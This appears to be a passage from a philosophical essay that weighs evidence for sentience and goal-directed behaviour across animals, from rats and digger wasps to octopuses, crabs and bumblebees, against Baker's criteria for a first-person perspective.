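Adams also found that after long training, rats kept pressing a lever that used to deliver food pellets, even though the pellets had made them sick and they would refuse one if offered it. Psychologists take the pressing to have become a habit, which the lever and the box trigger without any thought of the food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a long series of studies that replicated the effect.

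How much practice it takes to form a habit depends heavily on the procedure. Bouton reports that about 360 pairings of press and pellet can be enough when the lever is available for a whole session, but the rats that pressed only during the tone were still acting for the pellet after nearly three times as many. The schedule of rewards explains much of the difference. Only about half of the tones had brought a pellet, and when every tone brought one, with the total number of pellets held constant, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once they can fully predict its result.

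Extensive training turns goal-directed actions into habits less dependably than textbook accounts imply. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which such training produced no habit, including one in which rats had learned two actions for two different foods. The record is worse with people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* describes experiments conducted between 2011 and 2016, none of which made people's behaviour habitual through repetition.

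Negative results are also hard to interpret. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they haven't made the outcome unattractive enough. A rat, like a person, has good reason to keep working for a reward it still likes. A drop in pressing after devaluation is therefore much stronger evidence of goal-directed action than continued pressing is of habit.

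If a rat has a standpoint on the world, it does not lose it when its action becomes a habit at about the 360th pellet. The test classifies actions rather than animals, and people also do a great deal out of habit. Baker's condition concerns what a creature is able to do, so one goal-directed action is enough to meet it. Rats also keep this ability after the habit forms. Bouton reports that they go back to acting for the food when they get an unexpected reward or move to a different box.

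### The digger wasp

The best-known case against crediting insects with purposes involves the wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, an experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett retold the story over about thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

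Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote about the digger wasp to its origin. Dennett and Hofstadter got it from the engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose likely source was a popular biology book from 1931. That book gave the result of forty repetitions of the experiment, which the French naturalist Henri Fabre had published in 1879. The same paragraph also included a different result from the Americans George and Elizabeth Peckham, which Wooldridge left out.

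Fabre himself had reported mixed results. In one colony, every wasp he tested repeated the inspection each time he moved the cricket. In another, some distance away, the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three attempts and pulled the cricket in. The Peckhams' wasp gave up the inspection on the fifth occasion one day, after four moves the next day, and after seven on the last day. Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from a different species, and Walter Teschner only three or four from a close relative of that species. Some of Teschner's wasps also had a practical reason to go in again, since they turned round in the burrow to drag the prey in backwards.

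Jane Brockmann published the most careful version of this test in 1985. For each of 31 wasps, she moved the prey to 15 different places in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times. Ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can easily get stuck in the tunnel.

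The wasp is therefore much less of an automaton than the story suggests. Baerends also showed this by swapping the contents of artificial nests. His wasps inspected each nest and then, sometimes as late as the next day, brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on what they had found. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that digger wasps keep track of up to nine burrows at a time among hundreds of nearly identical ones, and deliver food with an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

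But flexible behaviour can fall short of what Heyes and Dickinson required. A wasp could have a good memory for nests and a fixed rule to bring more caterpillars to those that have few. She would then adjust her deliveries very well without expecting them to achieve anything. The twelve wasps that never broke the routine don't prove that wasps lack goals, since overtrained rats are just as inflexible and rats certainly have goals. Testing whether a wasp drags in a cricket because of the result she expects would require changing what the action achieves or how much she wants that result.

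### Birds, fish and cuttlefish

Burton and Balleine count rodents, primates and some birds among the animals that learn what their actions lead to. The failures of the chicks and the pigeon don't contradict this, because they involved movements towards food or a signal for food, which may be controlled differently from an arbitrary action such as pressing a lever.

Crows pulling up food on a string may not be using a means to an end, though they clearly appear to be. In 2012 the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed that New Caledonian crows keep pulling because they see each pull bring the meat a little closer. Crows with no experience of strings do badly when they can't see the food approach. An animal could succeed in this way without any idea at the outset that pulling would get it the meat.

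The evidence on fish conflicts. In *Food or friends*, zebrafish learned to choose between two visual patterns, some for food and some for the sight of other fish. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the fish that had been working for food responded more slowly, though just as accurately. The researchers concluded that zebrafish represent their goals, as rats do. In *Insensitivity to reward shifts in zebrafish* (2019), zebrafish didn't respond when their reward unexpectedly got worse. The researchers suggest that too much training may have turned the swimming into a habit.

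Even the positive result is weaker evidence than success in a devaluation test would be. The zebrafish encountered the new reward while doing the task, so each response taught them something about its new outcome. The result is good evidence that a fish can detect a change from the reward it is used to, but it doesn't show that a fish can combine what it knows about its action with something it has learned separately about the reward.

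Cuttlefish have done something closer to this. In *Rapid taste aversion learning in adult cuttlefish, Sepia officinalis*, experimenters made the animals' favourite prey taste bitter with quinine and presented it until the cuttlefish stopped attacking it. One or three days later, 26 of 32 cuttlefish attacked a different prey when given the choice. They had evidently learned that the favourite tasted bad and remembered it. But they learned this by attacking it, so the bitter taste may simply have suppressed the attack. The rat experiment avoids this problem because the sickness never follows the lever press.

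*Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition* reports that cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day when shrimp, which they prefer, arrived every evening. When shrimp arrived only on some evenings, the cuttlefish ate crabs as usual. Each group changed its habits when the experimenters reversed the conditions. Cuttlefish seem to act on an expectation about the evening, but the researchers point out that those with unreliable shrimp may have eaten more crabs just because they had eaten less the night before.

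### Insects

Crickets behave much like rats in this kind of test. In *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, experimenters kept crickets without water for three days, then paired an odour with water four times. The next day, after drinking as much as they wanted, the crickets showed no significant preference for the odour. Further checks ruled out the possibility that they were too sluggish to explore. After extended training, drinking no longer removed the preference. In a similar study, honeybees responded less to an odour after experimenters had paired the sugar it signalled with bitter quinine.

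These insects respond to an odour according to how much they currently want what it signals, which rules out a simple reflex tying the odour to a movement. But following an attractive smell is the same sort of behaviour as the pigeon's pecking. It involves desire, one of Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, but the experiment does not test the other, which is whether the cricket believes that its own movement will get it the water.

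The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) describes an experiment by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues. Bumblebees learned that an artificial flower, a blue ring on the floor, held a reward. The team then moved the flower to the ceiling, out of reach, and left a ball nearby. Bees that had not been trained on this problem rolled the ball under the flower and used it to get to the reward. Scientific American reports that some reached the reward without the ball.

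Hiding the flower tests whether a bee is just repeating whatever brings the flower nearer, as a crow pulling a string might. According to the team's summary in *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, the bees still succeeded when the flower was out of sight before they started to move the ball and stayed hidden while they moved it. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that when bees had to push the ball through an opening before they reached the flower's side, 16 of 22 did so. In the last experiment, the bees saw the flower above one of two compartments before the experimenters hid it, and 23 of 30 rolled the ball into the correct compartment. Guessing would produce a score that good in about one of 400 such experiments.

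However, only 16 of the 23 successful bees went directly to the correct side, and the other seven tried the wrong side first. If the seven bees that failed also began on the wrong side, the first attempts split 16 to 14, which is about what guessing would give. The evidence would then depend on the bees that changed course, but a faint smell or a glimpse of the flower could explain that change as well as a memory could. The experiment with the opening doesn't have this weakness, although its single opening gave the bees fewer ways to go wrong.

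The bee results make it hard to maintain that insects only react to what is in front of them. But they don't show that the bees' ball-rolling depends on how much they want the sugar, because the team never changed the sugar's value. Existing methods could test this. Once a bee has learned to roll the ball, an experimenter could pair the sugar with quinine elsewhere, return the bee to the ball with the flower out of sight, and see whether it still pushes.

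## Testing for sentience, and which animals meet both conditions

A bee that stopped rolling the ball once its sugar turned bitter might still feel nothing, so Baker's first condition, sentience, needs its own tests. These are harder to devise because nobody can observe another creature's feelings. Adult humans can at least describe theirs, but researchers have to infer the feelings of babies and other animals from their brains and behaviour.

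Researchers now draw such inferences about many more animals than they did forty years ago. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* recounts that Eisemann and colleagues concluded in 1984 that pain was highly unlikely in invertebrates, except possibly in cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. It also points out circular reasoning in some early work, where researchers described a stimulus as painful and then took the animal's response as evidence of pain.

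### Two declarations

In July 2012, a group of neuroscientists at a conference in Cambridge signed *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (Low, 2012), which states that humans are not the only animals with the brain structures that generate consciousness. It attributes these structures to all mammals and birds and to many other creatures, including octopuses. It also states that nonhuman animals have "the capacity to exhibit intentional behaviors". Together, these claims come close to Baker's two conditions.

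It is much safer to claim that a monkey has the brain structures needed for feeling than that an octopus does. A monkey's brain has most of the parts a human brain has, whereas the octopus brain evolved separately, over more than 500 million years. Judging whether an octopus has the right structures requires knowing which features of a human brain matter for feeling, and researchers don't agree on that.

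New York University's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) is more cautious and covers more animals. It finds strong scientific support for conscious experience in non-human mammals and birds. It finds "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including cephalopods, insects and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives). It adds that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

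In *Jonathan Birch on Animal Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who helped organise the declaration, told the podcast host Sean Carroll how the organisers arrived at this wording. In a series of video calls, about forty researchers discussed which possibilities they all thought reasonable. They disagreed a great deal about consciousness itself, so they settled on what people ought to take seriously. Birch would have preferred the word "sentience", but most of the group thought the public would understand "consciousness" better.

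More than 280 researchers signed the declaration, and the number later reached 480. A critic writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, called it a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The critic has a point about the signatures, which measure opinion among people willing to sign. But "a realistic possibility" is a modest claim about risk, and someone who thinks crabs probably feel nothing could still sign. The declaration is therefore a good guide to how many experts would not rule out sentience in crabs, but a poor guide to whether crabs meet Baker's first condition.

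### Eight criteria

The most systematic attempt to grade the evidence began when the British government wanted to know whether its animal welfare legislation should cover octopuses and crabs. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) judged over 300 studies by eight criteria adapted from a 1991 list.

1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has sensory cells that respond to damaging stimuli. This is weak evidence by itself, since even a severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid.
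2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of the brain combine information from several senses, as the regions that seem to matter for feeling in humans do.
3. **Connections between the two.** Signals from the nociceptors reach those regions, and don't merely trigger a local reflex.
4. **Effects of drugs.** Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own chemicals change how it responds to harm, in the way one would expect if they eased a bad feeling.
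5. **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal weighs a harm against a reward and will put up with more of the one for more of the other.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** The animal tends or guards the injured place. Algae octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes.
7. **Associative learning.** The animal learns to avoid something harmless that has gone together with harm, or finds a new way to escape the harm.
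8. **Wanting pain relief.** An injured animal seeks out a painkiller, and an uninjured one doesn't.

Some kinds of learning are stronger evidence of sentience than others. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone even when they haven't noticed the connection. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, people seem to learn only when they have noticed it. So an animal that can learn across a gap may be conscious of the tone, if its learning works as ours does.

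The fourth criterion needs care because a drug might dull an animal's movements without easing any feeling. A study of crayfish largely avoids this difficulty. Fossat and colleagues stressed crayfish with electric fields and put them in a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed animals avoided the light and had more serotonin in their brains, and injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish made them avoid the light too. An anti-anxiety drug made the stressed animals explore the light arms again, whereas a drug that only made them sluggish would have reduced their exploration.

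Birch and colleagues graded the evidence for sentience by counting the criteria they were highly confident an animal met. Seven or eight counted as "very strong" evidence, five or six as "strong" and three or four as "substantial". They describe the scheme as a rule of thumb, because the criteria aren't equally important. Seeking pain relief, unlike having nociceptors, is impressive evidence by itself.

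They tested the criteria on animals at both extremes. Laboratory rats meet all eight, and jellyfish and sea anemones meet none convincingly. This test assumes that rats feel pain, which most scientists accept because rats have the same six-layered neocortex that seems to underlie experience in humans. Birds lack that layering but have a structure with similar connections. Fish have nothing that closely resembles either, so the neuroscientist Brian Key argues that they feel no pain. The behavioural criteria are meant for animals with unfamiliar brains, where they can be no more reliable than the analogy with mammals that justifies them.

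In 2021 octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs met five. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) again found that true crabs met five. The updated review of cephalopods, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), lowered the octopus's score to six and its rating from "very strong" to "strong". Cuttlefish also met six criteria, squid met five and nautiluses met one.

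Neither review of cephalopods concluded with confidence that any animal failed a criterion. Species scored low only because too few people had studied them. This is fair to a nautilus, but it means that a species tends to gain points as it is studied more. Negative results do lower the confidence. One team found that prawns rub an antenna after researchers put acid on it, for example, but another found no such rubbing in three other crustaceans. Still, because the scheme hardly ever records a failure, it is better at identifying animals with some evidence of sentience than animals that feel nothing.

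Parliament accepted the advice, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers both cephalopods and decapods. Browning, Burn and colleagues acknowledge in *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) that the evidence is incomplete and that scientists still disagree about how to interpret it.

### Weighing harm against reward

An animal that meets the fifth criterion by weighing a burn against a meal appears to have the connection between feeling and pursuing that Baker's two conditions do not require and the imaginary patchwork animal lacks. Schnell, Browning and colleagues report in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that some scientists think pleasure and pain exist to give an animal a common scale for comparing things as different as heat and sugar.

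The best-known experiments use hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and will swap a poor shell for a better one. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave crabs electric shocks through wires fitted to their shells and recorded the voltage at which each crab left. Crabs in preferred shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in less preferred shells left at 15.0. In a separate experiment at a constant 8 volts, 4 of 33 crabs in preferred shells left, compared with 8 of 22 in less preferred shells. The crabs seemed to tolerate more shock to keep a better shell.

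Birch and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. First, if the shells made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would still appear in 4.65 per cent of such experiments. That is just under the customary 5 per cent threshold, but the more usual test, which allows for a gap in either direction, gives 9.3 per cent. Second, the shells differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crab in the less preferred ones, and crabs that left early may have had a worse shock.

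Barry Magee and Elwood avoided the problem of shape by changing the water instead of the shell. They shocked some crabs in water that smelled of a predator, where leaving the shell would be dangerous. The smell didn't change the average voltage at which crabs left, but it made them much more likely to stay in their shells throughout, even at 25 volts. A strong smell of mussel, which is food, had the same effect, so the result doesn't clearly show that the crabs were weighing one danger against another. Birch and colleagues conclude that smells affect the decision to leave, but have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs.

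One reason for strictness is that even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, appears to make trade-offs. A hungry worm will put up with a threat that a well-fed worm avoids. But this seems to be because hunger makes the worm less able to detect the threat, so it doesn't have to compare food with danger. Hungry cuttlefish are likewise slower to flee from vibrations like those of an approaching predator, and Schnell and colleagues note that the same explanation might apply.

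Matilda Gibbons and colleagues published a better-designed experiment on bumblebees in 2022. They offered bees a choice of feeders, some at room temperature and some heated to 55 °C, and marked the two kinds with different colours. The heated feeders always held strong sugar solution. When the cool feeders held equally strong solution, the bees avoided the heated feeders. As the researchers weakened the solution in the cool feeders, the bees went to the heated ones more often.

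The experiment varied the sugar on offer elsewhere, so hunger dulling the bees' sense of heat doesn't explain the result well. The bees also relied on colours they had learned, so they were comparing remembered heat with remembered sweetness before they touched either. If the heat feels bad to a bee, that feeling helps decide where it goes. The experiment doesn't establish that the heat feels bad, since a machine could weigh two numbers in the same way. It does show that bees differ from the patchwork animal, and it is cleaner evidence on this point than anyone has for crabs or octopuses. Octopuses give up attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, but nobody has tested whether they would accept more stings for better prey.

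### An octopus and a painkiller

Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment on pygmy octopuses is the main evidence that an invertebrate wants relief from pain. She used four groups of seven or eight animals and a tank with two chambers, one with dotted walls and one with striped walls.

1. Each octopus explored the tank, and Crook noted which chamber it preferred.
2. She injected some octopuses with dilute acetic acid and confined them to their preferred chamber. Others received harmless salt water.
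3. Later she gave some of them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and confined them to the chamber they had liked less.
4. Finally each octopus could choose between the chambers again.

Octopuses given acid avoided the chamber they used to prefer. Those given acid and then the anaesthetic lidocaine chose the chamber where the lidocaine had taken effect. Lidocaine did not affect the chamber choice of octopuses that had not been given acid. The acid also made the animals groom the injected spot and strip away skin with their beaks, and lidocaine stopped the grooming and the activity in their nerves.

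The octopuses seem to remember where the pain stopped. But Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked a control group of octopuses that received acid and then an injection of salt water in the less preferred chamber. Without this group, it is hard to tell whether the treated animals liked the lidocaine chamber or merely disliked the other one. This is why the octopus lost its point for the eighth criterion. The missing group doesn't affect the grooming evidence or the finding that octopuses learn to avoid a place where they were hurt.

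Chickens have passed a simpler test of the same kind. In an experiment published in 2000, lame broiler chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate.

### Seeing with and without awareness

Almost all of this research is about pain, because it is meant to guide animal welfare. Conscious seeing would also satisfy Baker's broader condition. Researchers have an advantage in testing for it, because they know a good deal about what people can do with things they see without awareness.

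Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, describe an experiment on macaques by Ben-Haim and colleagues. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. People who consciously see the cue learn the rule and find the target faster. If the cue is too brief for them to notice, it draws their attention to the wrong side and slows them down. The macaques showed the same two effects. The experiment is unusually informative because unconscious processing reverses the effect of the cue rather than just weakening it. The simplest explanation is that macaques, like people, see some things consciously and others unconsciously.

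This method finds a kind of behaviour that consciousness causes in humans and looks for it in another species. Dung and Newen think it is essential but too narrow, since an animal might be conscious in a way that supports different behaviour. They would also accept weaker signs, such as memory of what an animal found, where and when. Using weaker signs will mean counting some animals that feel nothing as sentient, so a verdict that depends on them should be more tentative. Browning and Birch note that researchers still need better ways to separate conscious from unconscious *feelings*. No test for pain yet matches the macaque experiment.

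Like the macaques, babies can't report what they experience. Passos-Ferreira (2023), in *Are Infants Conscious?*, proposes identifying the behaviour and brain activity that accompany experience in adults, then looking for them in babies. She doesn't trust casual impressions, because a two-month-old's smile at her mother may show recognition or may be automatic. On balance she concludes that newborns are conscious, which must be true if, as Baker claims, newborns are persons. The reasoning is the same for animals, so someone who accepts it for babies can't dismiss it for dogs merely because dogs don't talk.

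### One model of a moving animal

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein took another route, in a paper called "What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness". Instead of collecting signs of pain, they asked what a brain has to do for its owner to have any experience at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. In vertebrates, the basic capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and not on the cortex.
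2. The midbrain provides it by combining information about the animal's body, its needs and its surroundings into a single model, which the animal uses to decide what to do next.
3. Insect brains contain structures that do the same job, above all the *central complex*, which lies in the middle of the brain.
4. So insects probably have experiences.

The second step makes sense for anything that moves. When a bee turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes. To distinguish this from movement in the world, the bee has to account for its own motion, and it must do so for all its senses at once to get a single set of directions. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed something like this in a fruit fly walking on a ball. As the fly turned, a patch of activity moved around a ring of tissue in its central complex, like a compass needle, and it kept following the turns in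 the dark.

This proposal bears on both sentience and point of view. Such a model represents things as near or far from the animal at its centre, and as worth approaching or avoiding. The model is about the world, so an animal that has one has something like intentionality. If Barron and Klein are right, the model also makes experience possible. Baker's term "origin" left it unclear what unites feeling with acting. On this account one structure supports both, so no animal built this way could be a patchwork animal.

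A hungry nematode moves about more, but it doesn't seem to head for a place where it once found food, as a hungry ant or bee does. Barron and Klein therefore think that nematodes lack the kind of model their account requires.

Critics have attacked both the first and second steps. Key, with Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman, replied that we can learn nothing about subjective experience from insects. Key thinks that feeling requires a cortex, so he rejects the claim about the midbrain on which the rest of the argument depends. The main evidence for that claim comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who described children born with almost no cortex who are awake, smile and show distress. But such children usually have some cortex left. And even if damage to the midbrain abolishes experience, the midbrain might only support experience that other parts of the brain produce.

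The second step is the weaker one. Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, replied in "Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?" One can build a robot that keeps a single model of itself and its surroundings and uses it to choose between recharging and carrying on, but most people would not conclude that the robot feels anything. Barron and Klein can answer that they are describing what the model does in animals known to have experience, not defining experience. But then the inference to insects holds only if nothing else in a vertebrate brain matters to experience. Ludwig's example of the reaching arm adds to the difficulty, because the body-centred tracking involved is not felt.

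I think Barron and Klein make a good case that insects have the spatial and practical side of a point of view. Whether insects also feel anything depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

### Which animals meet the conditions

The table applies Baker's criteria to eight kinds of animal. "Firm" means that several lines of evidence agree and few researchers object. "Fair" means good evidence with a known gap, and "thin" means that a few results support the claim but a simpler explanation accounts for them about as well. These grades are stricter than the official ones, under which both octopuses and true crabs have "strong" evidence of sentience. Since an animal has to meet every condition, each verdict matches the lowest grade it depends on. "Imitation" means reproducing another's action, not just joining in or learning where the food is.

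| Animal | Sentience | Intentional behaviour | Imitation | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Firm: brain much like ours | Firm: makes tools to get food | Fair: copies gestures once taught | Firm | Fair |
| Dog | Firm: mammalian brain | Firm: finds means to ends, and rats pass the strictest tests | Fair: repeats an owner's action once trained | Firm | Fair |
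| Chicken | Firm: lame birds eat more painkiller | Fair: hens avoid the place of a food they have had their fill of | Thin: chicks learn from others what not to peck | Fair | Thin |
| Fish | Fair: trout rub acid-injected lips on gravel, less so after morphine | Fair: wrasse scrape off marks; zebrafish results conflict | Thin: follow one another | Fair | Thin |
| Octopus | Fair: six of eight criteria | Fair: opens boxes and carries shells to shelter in later | Thin: may learn a choice by watching | Fair | Thin |
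| Crab | Fair: five of eight criteria | Thin: learns mazes and compares shells | None | Thin | None |
| Bee | Fair: weighs heat against sugar | Fair: rolls a ball under a hidden flower | Thin: learns by watching, but improves on what it saw | Fair | Thin |
| Nematode | None: hunger dulls its sense of threat | None: moves more when hungry, without heading anywhere | None | None | None |

The columns for sentience and intentional behaviour aren't independent. A bee that weighs heat against sugar provides evidence for both, as does an octopus that learns to avoid a chamber. An animal that behaves flexibly will tend to do well in both columns, whether or not it feels anything. This matters most for the octopus, the crab and the bee, because the case for their sentience depends mainly on behaviour, whereas for mammals and birds there is separate evidence from the brain.

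On Carruthers's higher-order theory, most of the sentience column would say "none".

"Fish" and "crab" each cover thousands of species, and researchers have studied very few of them. Birch and colleagues defend generalising from those few by arguing that everybody does the same with mammals, for which much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. Generalising is reasonable among close relatives, but findings from trout are less useful as evidence about sharks, because their lineages separated more than 400 million years ago.

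If imitation is required, every animal except the nematode rates lower, and the size of the drop doesn't match how much of a point of view the animal seems to have. Chimpanzees and dogs still rate fairly well only because people have trained some of them to copy. Bees rate about as well as chickens. In a 2017 study, Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for a reward. When their own turn came, the observers mostly used the nearest ball instead. This is emulation rather than imitation, but it would be odd to count it against the idea that bees have a point of view.

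### Whether the criterion reaches too far

In a paper for *Naturalism, the First-Person Perspective and the Embodied Mind* (2014), a journal issue about her work, Baker attributed the rudimentary perspective to many species, "perhaps all mammals". By her own criterion that now looks too narrow, because the evidence for birds is nearly as good as for mammals, and there is a fair case for fish, octopuses and bees. She left room for a wider range, since she thought the perspective arose gradually. She also presents it there as an advantage of her view that it leaves the biological continuity of the animal kingdom unbroken. A perspective that began with the first mammals would fit that continuity less well than one that began much earlier.

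The criterion gives a bee a first-person perspective only if the bee feels something and acts on what it wants. Someone who is sure that there is nothing it is like to be a bee might see this as a reason to reject the criterion, but on that view bees fail the first condition and so get no perspective. A bee would be a counterexample to Baker's criterion only if it felt the heat, wanted the sugar and weighed one against the other, yet had no standpoint, which is much harder to believe than that bees feel nothing.

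Another objection is that a category containing both newborn babies and bumblebees is too broad to be interesting. This is true for some purposes, since belonging to it doesn't show how rich an animal's experience is or how much we owe the animal. But including bees doesn't affect Baker's distinction between babies and animals, which relies on babies' remote capacity for a robust first-person perspective. It does make it stranger that, in her theory, a rudimentary perspective brings a new entity into existence only in humans. The more kinds of animal acquire such a perspective without a new entity coming into existence, the more the human case needs an explanation.

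Requiring that an animal's feelings affect its goals would narrow the criterion a little. Bees do well by that standard, while crabs remain uncertain. According to Schnell and colleagues, an injured squid never grooms or guards its wound, even when the wound is within reach. Its nerves become more sensitive all over its body, including on the uninjured side, and it flees from threats sooner and for longer. If a squid feels its injury, it may feel something more like general alarm than the localized pain a dog feels from a thorn in its paw. That feeling would still affect what the squid does next, so the squid would meet the narrower criterion.
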